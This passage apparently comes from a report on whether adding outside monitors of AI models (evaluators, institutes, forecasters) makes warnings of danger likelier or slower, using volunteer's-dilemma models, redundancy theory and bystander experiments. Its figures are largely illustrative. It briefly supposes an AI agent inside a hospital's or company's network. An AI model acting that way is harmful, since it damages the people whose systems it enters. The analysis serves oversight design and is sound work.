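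When Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested groups of three to about 100 people in *Yes, I’ll do it*, their behavior did not closely match the formula, so the percentages describe an incentive and are not forecasts.

For an outside evaluator that depends on a developer for access, K might include losing access to the next model, losing a contract, being sued for breach of confidentiality, and embarrassment if the danger turns out to be imaginary. U is only the evaluator's own gain from having someone deal with the danger, which may be a tiny part of the public's gain. K/U might be near 0.2 for an evaluator that cares a great deal about safety, and nearer 0.8 for one that could not survive without the developer's business. These ratios are only illustrative. The lone monitor in the table always speaks only because the model assumes that K is less than U. If K exceeds U, the evaluator stays silent even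 when it is alone.

Agreeing beforehand on an owner, the one monitor who will speak, would solve the dilemma. The others stay silent, so the owner has to choose between U − K and nothing, and it speaks even without the threat of a penalty. This can work on a deliberate free-rider as well as on someone who is merely hesitant, because the owner can no longer count on anyone else. Diekmann concluded that the game has a definite rational solution only if the parties can communicate freely. But an owner whose K exceeds its U will still say nothing. If the owner misses the signal, everyone else may stay silent because they believe the owner is dealing with it.

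The model also assumes that one person is enough to raise the alarm. The EU's scientific panel needs a majority to send an alert, so a member could prepare one that is never sent.

### When some monitors have less to lose

AI monitors differ in what they lose by speaking up and what they gain from a warning. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, allowed for such differences, and the same method then gave a strange answer. Suppose a government institute loses a tenth as much by speaking as it gains from a warning, and an evaluator loses half as much as it gains. The evaluator is indifferent between speaking and staying silent only if the institute stays silent half the time, and the institute is indifferent only if the evaluator stays silent a tenth of the time. The evaluator therefore speaks 90% of the time and the institute 50%, even though the evaluator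 has more to lose relative to its gain. Diekmann's example is three people who see someone drowning, only one of whom can swim, and by this reasoning the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer.

Another prediction, closer to common sense, is that the swimmer goes in. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed that people who can't communicate look for an outcome that stands out to all of them. Here the swimmer stands out, so everyone expects the swimmer to act. A formal theory by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten predicts the same outcome. Diekmann found that pairs of students behaved much more like this. When one student had a very low cost and the other a high one, only 5% of the low-cost students stayed silent. Groups of five showed no clear pattern.

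If monitors behave this way and some have less to lose by speaking than others, the one with the least to lose should speak up, whatever the size of the group. But everyone has to know who that monitor is, and that monitor has to have seen the danger. Forecasters risk little by warning but see mostly public data, while employees and contracted evaluators see more and have more to lose, so the monitor with the least to lose may not know of the danger. Confidential contracts also make it hard for each monitor to judge what the others would lose by speaking.

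A monitor may not know how many others have seen the same evidence. Glazer, Hassin and Nowik (2025), in *Bystanders*, compare cases where the number of possible helpers is fixed with cases where it is random. When the number is random, each person is more likely to act, but the chance that at least one person acts is lower. This is a reason to tell monitors who else has the evidence, even though some may then feel less need to speak.

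### When monitors can wait

A monitor that stays silent at first can still raise the alarm later. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, points out that when parties can observe one another, each must decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else will go first. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, analysed a waiting game of this kind. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg (2019), in *Preemption Contests Between Groups*, later solved a game that includes Bliss and Nalebuff's as a special case.

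In the waiting game, each monitor knows its own cost of speaking, c, but only the probability distribution of the others' costs. Everyone still gains U from a warning, but both the benefit and the cost of speaking shrink over time at a rate ρ. A monitor that would gain U − c by speaking now therefore loses ρ(U − c) per unit of time by waiting, but it saves c if another monitor speaks first.

A monitor with less to lose from speaking up gains less by leaving it to others and loses more by waiting, so it speaks sooner. The monitor with the least to lose always speaks first, and the others don't have to speak. This holds even when nobody knows in advance which monitor that is, but the waiting delays the warning.

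Adding monitors affects this delay in two ways. A monitor with a given cost waits longer, in proportion to N − 1, because someone else is more likely to speak at any moment. But a larger group is also more likely to include a monitor with a very low cost. Barbieri and colleagues show that either effect can be stronger, depending on how the costs are distributed. For a single group, their formula for the expected delay is:

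(1/ρ) × ((N − 1)/N) × the average of c/(U − c), where c is the lowest cost in the group

The table applies this formula to two invented groups. In both, U is 1, the average cost is 0.2 and a warning loses about 1% of its value each day. Every cost within the stated range is equally likely.

| Monitors | Average delay, costs from 0.15 to 0.25 | Average delay, costs from almost 0 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
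| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 11.3 days | 8.4 days |
| 5 | 16.0 days | 6.1 days |
| 10 | 17.0 days | 3.5 days |

A lone monitor has nobody to wait for, so adding a second causes a delay, whether the losses they would face for speaking up are similar or very different. Adding more monitors after that lengthens the delay if those losses are similar and shortens it if they vary widely.

The delays also depend on how fast a warning loses its value. If it lost 1% an hour, the delays in the table would be in hours instead of days. Monitors would speak sooner about a faster danger, but waiting would destroy the same share of the warning's value. This assumes that the value declines smoothly, but a warning about an agent inside a hospital's network might lose nearly all of its value at one moment.

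Someone always speaks eventually in this game because every monitor's cost is below its benefit. Barbieri and colleagues note that if some costs can exceed U, monitors with those costs never speak, and it is possible that nobody will. A larger group can then help. If each monitor independently had a 30% chance of never being willing to speak, the chance of permanent silence would be 30% with one monitor but only about 0.2% with five. However, five evaluators working under the same contract terms might all be unwilling together, so the chance could stay near 30%.

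In other models, too, larger groups are sometimes more likely to produce a volunteer. Weesie finds that the probability that someone volunteers may rise with group size if parties are uncertain enough about one another. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, assumes that some people dislike situations whose odds they don't know. In her model, adding people to a small group can make a volunteer less likely, but larger groups always have one because some of their members volunteer whatever the others do.

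Monitors and the public may disagree about whether a larger group is better. Barbieri and colleagues find that almost every member of a single group expects to do better as the group grows, even if the delay gets longer, because each is less likely to have to speak up. The public doesn't have to speak up in any case, so it gets no such benefit and is worse off when a larger group means a longer delay. Monitors could therefore be content with an arrangement that produces slow warnings.

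Rewarding the first monitor to speak has the same effect as reducing what a monitor loses by speaking. In the same model, everyone waits longer if the private benefit of acting falls, so public credit for the first warning should shorten the delay. If the credit outweighed that loss, monitors might instead race to be first and publish warnings before checking them.

### When nobody is sure there is a danger

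The models so far assume that every monitor knows the danger is real. But a monitor often has only an ambiguous test result, and it may take the silence of others as a sign that they found nothing. This can keep all the monitors silent even if they would lose nothing by speaking up.

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) say an *informational cascade* begins when it makes sense for a person to copy those who went before, whatever that person's own evidence shows. In one of their examples, a referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper is more inclined to reject it, and a referee who learns of two rejections is even more inclined to do so. Only rejections can cascade, because one acceptance ends the process. Similarly, only silence can cascade among monitors if one alarm is enough to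 end it.

Suppose several monitors examine an AI model in turn. Each runs its own test, which gives the right answer three times in four. Each can see whether earlier monitors raised the alarm, but not their test results. Before any tests, the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. A monitor raises the alarm if it thinks danger is more likely than not. If it thinks the chances are even, it is equally likely to raise the alarm or stay silent.

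The model is dangerous, but the first monitor's test wrongly indicates that it is safe, so that monitor stays silent. The second monitor's test indicates danger, but the monitor infers from the first one's silence that the first test indicated safety. The two results cancel out, leaving even odds, and the second monitor happens to stay silent. The third monitor's test also indicates danger, which on its own would mean a 75% chance that the model is dangerous. But the first monitor's silence must have followed a safe result, and the second's could have followed either a safe result or a result indicating danger that left it undecided. Given both silences, the third monitor puts the chance of danger at only 42% and stays silent.

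Two of the three tests so far have indicated danger, but nobody has spoken up. The third monitor would have stayed silent whatever its test showed, so the fourth learns nothing from that silence and is in the same position as the third. The same is true of every later monitor, so nobody will speak up.

With these numbers, a lone monitor misses a real danger 25% of the time, and two monitors both stay silent about 16% of the time. That figure stays the same however many more monitors are added. If each acted on its own test alone, three monitors would all miss the danger less than 2% of the time, though they would also raise more false alarms. The starting odds of one in two are far too high for most real dangers, but they represent a case in which a monitor with no test result would be undecided about speaking. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions a cascade,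 right or wrong, is almost certain to begin in a long enough sequence.

Copying others makes sense only if their silence is informative. In the ten-monitor volunteer's dilemma with K/U at 0.2, a monitor that is certain of a danger still stays silent 84% of the time, so one monitor's silence is weak evidence of safety. A monitor that doesn't know why the others are silent could easily overestimate how informative their silence is, and free-riding by some monitors could convince others that there is nothing to report. Similarly, a cloud company might be reassured that an evaluator has published no concerns, without knowing that the evaluator's contract forbids publishing them.

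Cascades are easy to break because they rest on the evidence of the first few people, however many others follow. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one public result can make people use their own evidence again, even if that result is slightly less reliable than a private test. They also simulate 1,000 people choosing in sequence, where either choice can cascade and private tests are right three times in four. The group ends up making the right choice 81% of the time without public results, and 98% of the time with an average of ten public results over the whole sequence. Monitors could get a similar benefit by publishing their test results as well as their conclusions.

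The order in which monitors decide also matters. If the most accurate one goes first, the others have reason to follow it, and their own information is lost. An early all-clear from a respected evaluator could therefore do harm even if that evaluator is usually right. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least accurate to decide first, or for early decisions to stay hidden until several people have made theirs. AI monitors could keep early decisions hidden by recording their conclusions before they see anyone else's. But monitors that can choose when to decide have a reason to wait and learn from the others, besides wanting to avoid the burden of speaking up.

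### What an extra monitor changes

Adding a monitor makes warnings rarer or later when the newcomer is much like the existing monitors. This happens in the volunteer's dilemma when all monitors have the same amount to lose by speaking up, and in the waiting game when they have similar amounts to lose. Warnings come earlier or are more certain when the newcomer may have much less to lose than the rest, or when a lone monitor might never have spoken. The models' predictions differ mainly because of their assumptions about how much monitors' potential losses vary and whether each monitor's willingness to speak is independent of the others'. In a cascade, these losses don't matter, and a monitor added after the second contributes nothing unless the others can see its evidence.

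Suppose a developer already has three outside evaluators, all of which depend on it for access. A fourth on the same terms would give each of them one more evaluator to wait for before speaking up. A university group that needs nothing from the developer would be more likely to shorten the delay before a warning, but only if it could see the same evidence, which the developer usually controls. These predictions rest on guesses about what each monitor would lose by speaking up, and an evaluator that looks dependent may care more about its reputation for honesty than about its next contract.

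## Models of redundancy: when a second monitor helps

A monitor that is willing to speak up can still miss a danger. A second monitor may catch what the first misses, and the simplest theory of redundancy predicts a large benefit. The benefit shrinks if the monitors tend to make the same mistakes, or if each makes less effort because the other is there.

### The case for duplication

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau challenged the assumption that overlapping government agencies are wasteful. Engineers duplicate critical parts so that a machine keeps working when one fails, and Landau argued that government could gain the same protection. Jonathan Bendor took up the argument in his book *Parallel Systems* (1985). Farnam Street quotes one of his examples, a car with two braking circuits, either of which can stop the car. If each circuit fails once in 100 emergencies, and one circuit's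 failure doesn't make the other's more likely, both fail once in 10,000. A third such circuit would reduce that to one in a million. The chance that several independent parts all fail is the product of their individual chances of failing.

Overlap can also reveal hidden mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), a blog post that draws on Landau, gives an example from American defence spending. The Pentagon was paying an average of over $400 million per rocket launch, and nobody could be sure that this was too much until SpaceX offered launches to low Earth orbit for under $100 million. SpaceX was a competitor rather than a monitor, but a developer with only one evaluator has a similar problem. If the evaluator finds nothing, the developer can't tell whether the AI model is safe or the evaluator missed something.

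### How many monitors must agree

A monitor can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Suppose three monitors examine the same AI models. Each flags 70% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, and their errors are independent. The group's rate of each error depends on how many monitors must agree before anyone acts.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | False alarms about safe models | Out of 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous |
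|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 70% | 10% | 7 caught, 99 false alarms |
| Any one of three | 97.3% | 27.1% | 9.7 caught, 268 false alarms |
| Two of three | 78.4% | 2.8% | 7.8 caught, 28 false alarms |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.1% | 3.4 caught, 1 false alarm |

When any one alarm is enough, a danger goes unnoticed only if all three monitors miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. But this rule also raises a false alarm unless all three judge a safe model correctly, which they do only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but catches only about half as many dangers as a lone monitor would. Requiring two of the three to agree catches more dangers than a lone monitor and raises fewer false alarms.

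The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied the same trade-off in organisations that choose which projects to accept. They compared a *polyarchy*, in which either of two firms can accept a project, with a *hierarchy*, in which two bureaus must both approve it. If the firms and bureaus are equally good judges, the polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones.

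Sah and Stiglitz reduce the choice between the two systems to what should happen when the judges disagree. Two of the monitors above disagree on 42% of dangerous models and 18% of safe ones, so a split verdict is some evidence of danger. But if one model in a hundred is dangerous, acting on a split verdict is worthwhile only if a missed danger is more than about 42 times as bad as a false alarm.

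With three monitors, a single alarm is weaker evidence of danger. Exactly one monitor raises the alarm for 18.9% of dangerous models and 24.3% of safe ones, so the silence of the other two outweighs it. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, acting on a single alarm makes sense only if missing a danger is more than about 127 times as bad as a false alarm, while acting on two alarms makes sense above about six times. The two-of-three rule is therefore best when a missed danger is between about six and 127 times as bad. A stolen model or an attack on a hospital could easily be more than 127 times as bad as delaying a product by a few days, in which case a single alarm would be enough to act on.

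Choosing a rule only to minimize errors would be a mistake. *Redundancy in Decision-Making Systems*, a paper with applications to target detection and electronic faults, shows how to find the number of votes that makes a wrong decision least likely. In this example the answer is to require all three votes, because safe models are so common that avoiding false alarms matters most. The monitors would then be wrong about 0.8% of the time, compared with only 1% for a monitor that never raised the alarm.

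The table does not show that majority rule improves detection only if each monitor would catch more than half of the dangers. If each caught 40%, two of three would agree about only 35% of them. The effect is much stronger in a large group such as the EU's scientific panel, where 31 of 60 members must support an alert. If each member independently had a 60% chance of recognising a given danger, the panel would reach a majority about 93% of the time, compared with about 4% if each had a 40% chance. These figures are not forecasts, because members discuss the evidence before they vote, but they show why it matters that most of the panel may not read the documents behind an alert.

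The same arrangement of monitors can be strict or lenient, depending on what happens when they stay silent. A space agency can err by launching a shuttle that should have stayed on the ground or by grounding one that could have flown safely. Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and used it to examine how NASA's organisation contributed to the loss of the shuttle. Sah and Stiglitz make the general point that requiring everyone's approval gives everyone a veto, so if every office must approve a launch, any office can stop it.

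A developer that needed all three monitors' approval to release an AI model would therefore hold back 97.3% of dangerous models and 27.1% of safe ones. If it could release a model unless all three objected, it would hold back only 34.3% of the dangerous ones. Both rules could be described as requiring unanimity.

### When the most alarmed monitor decides

If any one monitor can sound the alarm, the outcome depends on whichever monitor rates the danger highest. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the *unilateralist's curse*. When several well-meaning parties can each take an action that affects everyone, the one that most overestimates its value is the most likely to act. A larger group is therefore more likely to take a harmful action, even if nobody in it is reckless. Three of the monitors in the example would raise a false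 alarm on 27% of safe models, and ten would do so on 65%.

Bostrom and his colleagues proposed that people in this position should be more willing to defer to the group's judgement. Sah and Stiglitz reached a related conclusion by letting each judge choose how much evidence to require. In their model, firms in a polyarchy set a higher standard than bureaus in a hierarchy, because nobody will recheck what they accept and other firms have already rejected some of the projects they see.

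Three monitors keep much of their advantage over one even if each requires stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Suppose that each monitor gives every AI model a danger score, and that the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width. A lone monitor with a 10% false alarm rate catches 70% of dangerous models. For three monitors to have the same combined false alarm rate, each must reduce its own rate to about 3.5%. Each then catches only about half of the dangerous models, but together they catch 87%.

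Allowing for this adjustment can also change which system is better. Sah and Stiglitz found that, with fixed standards, a polyarchy compares less well with a hierarchy as good projects become rarer. When they let the judges adjust their standards, in a simple case where a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, the polyarchy did better whenever good projects were in the minority. Real dangers are probably a minority of the cases AI monitors examine, which favours letting any one monitor raise the alarm. But a missed danger and a false alarm are rarely equally bad, so the result supports this only weakly.

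The volunteer's dilemma leads to too few warnings, whereas the unilateralist's curse leads to too many, because speaking up is easy and someone may be wrong. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access is more likely to say too little, while a forecaster who gains attention from warnings and loses nothing by them is more likely to say too much.

The curse also depends on whether the action can be undone. Publishing instructions for misusing a model is irreversible, so one mistaken monitor can do lasting harm. Privately alerting someone who will check the alarm is far less risky. Suppose any one of the three monitors can trigger a review, and the reviewer independently confirms 90% of real dangers and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. This process would catch 87.6% of dangers and wrongly condemn 1.4% of safe models, doing better on both counts than the two-of-three rule, but someone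 would have to review 27% of the safe models.

### Failures in common

All of these figures assume that the monitors' errors are independent. Engineers often allow for common-cause failure with the *beta-factor model*, which assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each part's failures come from causes that make all the parts fail together. The rest are independent. If each of n monitors misses a danger with probability q, the chance that they all miss it is roughly:

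βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

Each of the three monitors in the example misses 30% of dangers. If a fifth of those misses have a common cause, all three miss a danger together 6% of the time for that reason alone. Their separate failures coincide another 1.4% of the time. The total is 7.4%, almost three times the 2.7% for independent monitors.

| Monitors | All miss, no common causes | All miss, 20% in common | All miss, 50% in common |
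|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.8% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| 10 | Less than 0.001% | 6.0% | 15.0% |

A second monitor helps in every column, but when monitors can fail from a common cause, further monitors soon add almost nothing. Adding monitors cannot reduce the chance of a miss below βq. Once a group has three monitors, finding and removing a common cause of failure will often help more than adding a fourth.

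Agreement between monitors is also less convincing when their errors share a cause. If a fifth of each monitor's false alarms come from a flaw in a test that all three use, all three raise a false alarm together about 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent. A government that assumed independence and required unanimity before acting would therefore act on about twenty times as many false alarms as it expected.

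β is hard to know in advance because parts that look separate can depend on the same thing. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites a DC-10 airliner whose hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage, so damage to that part destroyed them all. Similarly, three AI evaluators could have different staff and tests but rely on the same logs from the developer. Only experiments or records of past failures can show how large β is for a particular group.

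Adding a part can also create a new way for the whole system to fail. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that any new guard might be working for the terrorists. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, illustrates the risk with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. An extra engine makes it less likely that every engine will stop, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane.

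Suppose, using invented numbers, that each engine stops once in 1,000 flights and the plane can fly on any one that still works. Each engine also has a one-in-ten-million chance per flight of a fire that destroys the plane. A second and a third engine each make a crash less likely, but a fourth makes it more likely, because three engines would almost never all stop on the same flight and the fourth adds its own risk of fire.

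AI monitors can add risks of this kind. Every outside evaluator with access to a powerful model is another organisation where someone could steal or misuse it, and where a test could go wrong, as one did at the outside lab testing Gemini. This is a reason to secure evaluators' access, and perhaps to limit how many hold the most sensitive material. Forecasters who work from public data do not add these risks.

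### Monitors that rely on one another

Free-riding can begin before any monitor has seen a danger, because a monitor that expects others to be watching may look less carefully and so have nothing to report. Sagan called this *social shirking* and argued that it could make a larger guard force less effective than a smaller one.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply by the nuclear security researcher Bunn (2004), shows how much this depends on the numbers. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn considered milder versions in which each addition lowers every guard's remaining effectiveness by 15% or 5%. The table gives the effectiveness of the whole force, treated as the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

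| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition removes 15% | Each addition removes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even under Sagan's assumption, adding a second guard helps. The collapse at six guards happens because subtracting 15 points for each added guard leaves every guard completely ineffective. Bunn considers that implausible, since many facilities around the world have large guard forces. He also points out that nobody had published data on the real curve, so his milder versions are guesses too.

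Adding people can also make each of them more effective. Bunn reports that guards at some American nuclear plants expected to be hopelessly outgunned and said they would probably run from an attack. A larger force might give them a reason to stay and fight. An evaluator might likewise be more willing to challenge a developer if it knew others would examine the same evidence and could support its findings. But Bunn notes that rushed hiring can weaken background checks and reduce training, so new guards may be worse than existing ones for reasons unrelated to shirking.

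The economist Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derived the loss of effort from incentives instead of assuming it. In the model, every monitor is punished if an error goes undetected, and each one weighs that risk against the burden of watching carefully. Each monitor always misses more as the team grows, but whether the whole team also misses more depends on how quickly the burden of being careful rises.

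Suppose a lone monitor chooses to work hard enough to miss only 30% of errors. If each halving of the miss rate takes the same effort, each member of a team of three misses 67%, and the team still misses 30%. If each halving takes twice as much effort as the one before, each member misses 55% and the team misses 16%, whereas the team would miss only 2.7% if each member worked as hard as it would alone. If each halving takes less effort than the one before, the team misses more than the lone monitor.

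The middle case seems the most realistic for AI, because monitors usually run the quick, obvious checks first and then need more and more effort to improve further. Cheng's model also assumes that monitors suffer when they miss something. But an outside evaluator that overlooks a danger may lose some of its reputation and nothing else. That gives it less reason to be thorough, whether or not other monitors are watching.

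Monitors can differ in their aims as well as their effort. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task when their aims may differ from the leader's. Using several agencies can help when none of them shares the leader's aims. It helps less if even one largely does, and several agencies may then achieve less than one would alone because each leaves the work to others. A government could therefore lose by adding evaluators if it already has one that is as concerned about safety as the government is. Ting also found that a leader who can take the task away from an agency may not need redundancy, so a credible threat to replace an evaluator might partly substitute for a second one.

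Shirking and common-cause failure are often hard to tell apart after the event. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the error went unnoticed partly because so many people were checking. If 100 reviewers had each had an independent 5% chance of noticing it, the chance that they would all miss it was only 0.6%. So either most of them had almost no chance of noticing, perhaps because they left the details to others, or they made the same mistake for the same reason, such as trusting the same drawings. Telling reviewers to try harder would help only if they had been shirking.

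### Safety that encourages risk

Sagan's remaining objection is that managers who feel well protected may take on more dangerous work. Norman compares them to drivers who go faster because they are wearing seat belts. An AI developer might similarly release models sooner, or give them more freedom, because several evaluators have examined them.

This effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit of good monitoring. Suppose a developer replaces one monitor that misses 30% of dangers with three that together miss 7.4%. It could release about four times as many dangerous models before the number of missed dangers returned to its old level. But if half of the three monitors' misses had a common cause, releasing twice as many would be enough to reach that level. A developer that wrongly believed its monitors were independent would think it could safely release eleven times as many.

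Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms separately and together, using a force that keeps hiring guards until people feel secure. Infiltration alone made the hiring policy backfire. Security improved at first, then fell as the force outgrew its managers' ability to supervise it, which led to still more hiring. Shirking alone made the force inefficient but didn't make the policy fail. Combined with infiltration, it made the damage worse. Overconfidence alone didn't cause a failure either, but managers kept expanding risky work until infiltration could easily cause trouble at the facility. When the simulated managers improved their supervision as they hired, security recovered.

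The finding about shirking depends on Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that guards would never fall below 55% of their normal effectiveness, however many colleagues they had. A force that needs ten fully effective guards then falls short with twelve, who do the work of 8.4, but has enough with twenty, who do the work of 11. Hiring enough guards can always overcome shirking if each one keeps doing at least half their normal work. The simulation used no data that could show whether guards would do that much.

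### How good a second monitor has to be

Suppose a government has one monitor that catches 90% of dangers and is considering having two, either of which could raise the alarm. Each might become less careful because it knows about the other. If their errors are independent, the pair does as well as the original monitor as long as each catches about 68% of dangers, because each then misses 32% and the chance that both miss is about 10%. Each monitor's miss rate could therefore triple before the pair did worse than the original monitor. If a fifth of their misses had a common cause, each would have to catch about 73%.

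The two monitors need not be equally good, because a second monitor's value depends on how many of the first one's misses it catches. If the first monitor relaxes and catches 80% of dangers instead of 90%, the second must catch half of the remainder to keep the combined rate at 90%. If the first falls to 70%, the second must catch two-thirds. The second monitor's overall success rate may be a poor guide to this. When the first catches 90% of dangers, the second could catch 85% and still find none that the first missed.

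If the first monitor works as hard as before, adding a second that catches even a few of its misses improves detection. But the pair will raise more false alarms. Two independent monitors that each wrongly flag 10% of safe models will together flag 19% of them. That rate is tolerable only if somebody has the time and skill to check the alarms before doing anything drastic. The second monitor must also be secure enough not to create a larger danger than the ones it finds.

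A government that wanted these benefits would look for a second monitor with its own tests and access to the evidence, and would hold each monitor responsible for what it missed. A monitor that reruns the first one's test on the same logs could still catch a mistake in how the first one ran it, but it would repeat any error in the test or the logs.

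## Experiments on bystanders, double checks and independent failure

An extra monitor is useful only if people still speak up when others could do so, and if the extra monitor notices things the others miss. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people speak up, mostly on students who believed a stranger was in trouble. Studies of whether a second checker notices what the first missed have used simulated cockpits, hospital wards and computer programs.

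### One person's chance of helping, and the group's

In Darley and Latané's experiment, a student at New York University sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be one, two or five other students. All the other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. His voice cut out after 125 seconds. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student in the room could not know what anyone else was doing. The experimenter, whom everybody would have thought responsible, had said beforehand that he would not be listening.

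The table shows how many students left the room to report the seizure before the voice cut out. The last column uses a formula from a footnote in Darley and Latané, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is one person's chance of reporting and n is the number of bystanders.

| Bystanders, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander would report |
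|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

A student who believed that four others were listening was much less likely to report the seizure than one who believed nobody else was. But the chance that somebody would report it hardly changed, because five people with a 31% chance each are together about as likely to produce a report as one person with an 85% chance. People often confuse each bystander's chance of reporting with the chance that anyone reports, which is what matters to the person having the seizure.

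In a larger group, the victim mainly lost time. By 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had gone for help, but nobody in the five-bystander condition had. Since 62% of the students in that condition eventually reported, the same formula gives a 99% chance that at least one of five real bystanders would have done so by the six-minute limit. This looks more like the waiting game than the simple volunteer's dilemma, in which a larger group is more likely to stay silent for good. But no student who had failed to report within three minutes did so later.

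The samples were small. The 31% represents four of 13 students, so one more report would have changed it by eight percentage points. The figures in the last column are calculated for hypothetical groups, because each session had only one real bystander.

Afterwards, the students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected what they did, though the results suggest it had. If people can't tell that they are holding back, asking AI monitors whether they rely on one another may not reveal much. It would be better to compare how quickly they report when they know they are alone and when they know others are monitoring too.

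In the same experiment, five students heard the other bystander say that he was training as a doctor and sometimes worked in an emergency ward. Yet all five reported the seizure, in 60 seconds on average. Five people are too few to show that an expert's presence helps, but there was no sign that they left the matter to him. Darley and Latané suggest that this is because anyone can report an emergency, whereas dealing with one may take skill or strength. The same reasoning may apply to most AI monitors, since they can only report problems.

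In Latané and Darley's other well-known 1968 experiment, people could see one another. Students sat filling in questionnaires while smoke began to enter the room. According to the online essay *Bystander Apathy*, 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke. When three real students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). When a student sat with two accomplices of the experimenters, who ignored the smoke, the student reported it 10% of the time.

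Here the group as a whole was less likely to report than one student alone. Three people acting independently, each with a 75% chance of reporting, would produce a report 98% of the time. The result probably differed from the seizure experiment because each student could see the others looking calm. Smoke coming into a room might mean a fire or a faulty heater, and people who hide their worry while they check everyone else's face will all conclude that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. It resembles the informational cascade, except that nobody has to go first.

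For AI monitors, this suggests that seeing other monitors show no concern deters warnings more than merely knowing that they exist. An evaluator who knows that two other organisations are testing the same model is like the students on the intercom, who knew that others were listening but couldn't see how they reacted. If both organisations have already published reports that raise no concerns, the evaluator is more like the participants in the smoke-filled room, who could see the others staying calm.

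### When the danger is plain

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled research from the 1960s to 2010 on more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced a person's likelihood of helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and disappeared in some of them. One explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and more surely, so they spend less time wondering what the others think.

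In an earlier experiment by Fischer, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. According to The Psychologist, when the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those who had another apparent participant beside them. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. The greater danger discouraged people who were alone only slightly, and it nearly eliminated the effect of company.

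The strongest evidence against the popular picture of passive crowds comes from street cameras. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues collected recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, from animated arguments to serious violence. Trained coders counted the bystanders and noted who tried to calm things down, for example by gesturing, stepping between the parties, pulling an aggressor away or comforting a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. The rates did not differ significantly between the three cities, although people consider central Cape Town much less safe than the other two places.

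An average conflict had about 16 bystanders, and nearly four of them intervened, so each bystander had roughly a one-in-four chance of helping. The victim had a nine-in-ten chance of being helped by at least one of them. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of help by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6. *Bystander Apathy* claims that in a larger group, each person is less likely to act, and so is the group as a whole. The smoke experiment supports the claim about the group as a whole, but these recordings are evidence against it.

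Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person would have been more willing to help if alone, so their result is compatible with diffusion of responsibility. They counted even one open-handed gesture as an intervention, which makes the rate look high, but the recordings had no sound, so they missed anyone who only shouted or threatened to call the police. Older studies found much lower rates. One study of police assault files found attempted mediation in 10.8% of cases, and another study found an intervention in 73.8%. Written records probably miss many small interventions, and the gap between those two studies suggests that such records are unreliable. The cameras also covered nightlife and business districts, where drink may have made some people bolder.

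Few AI signals are as obvious as a fist fight. An odd log entry or a jump in a test score is much more like the smoke, and a warning would be most useful at that early stage. By the time an agent is visibly inside another company's network, the danger is plain and the number of onlookers may hardly matter. The bystander experiments are therefore most worrying for the early period, when monitors could still prevent harm.

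### Volunteers for money

Experimenters can also pay people to play the volunteer's dilemma, which removes the emotion and fixes what each person stands to lose. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

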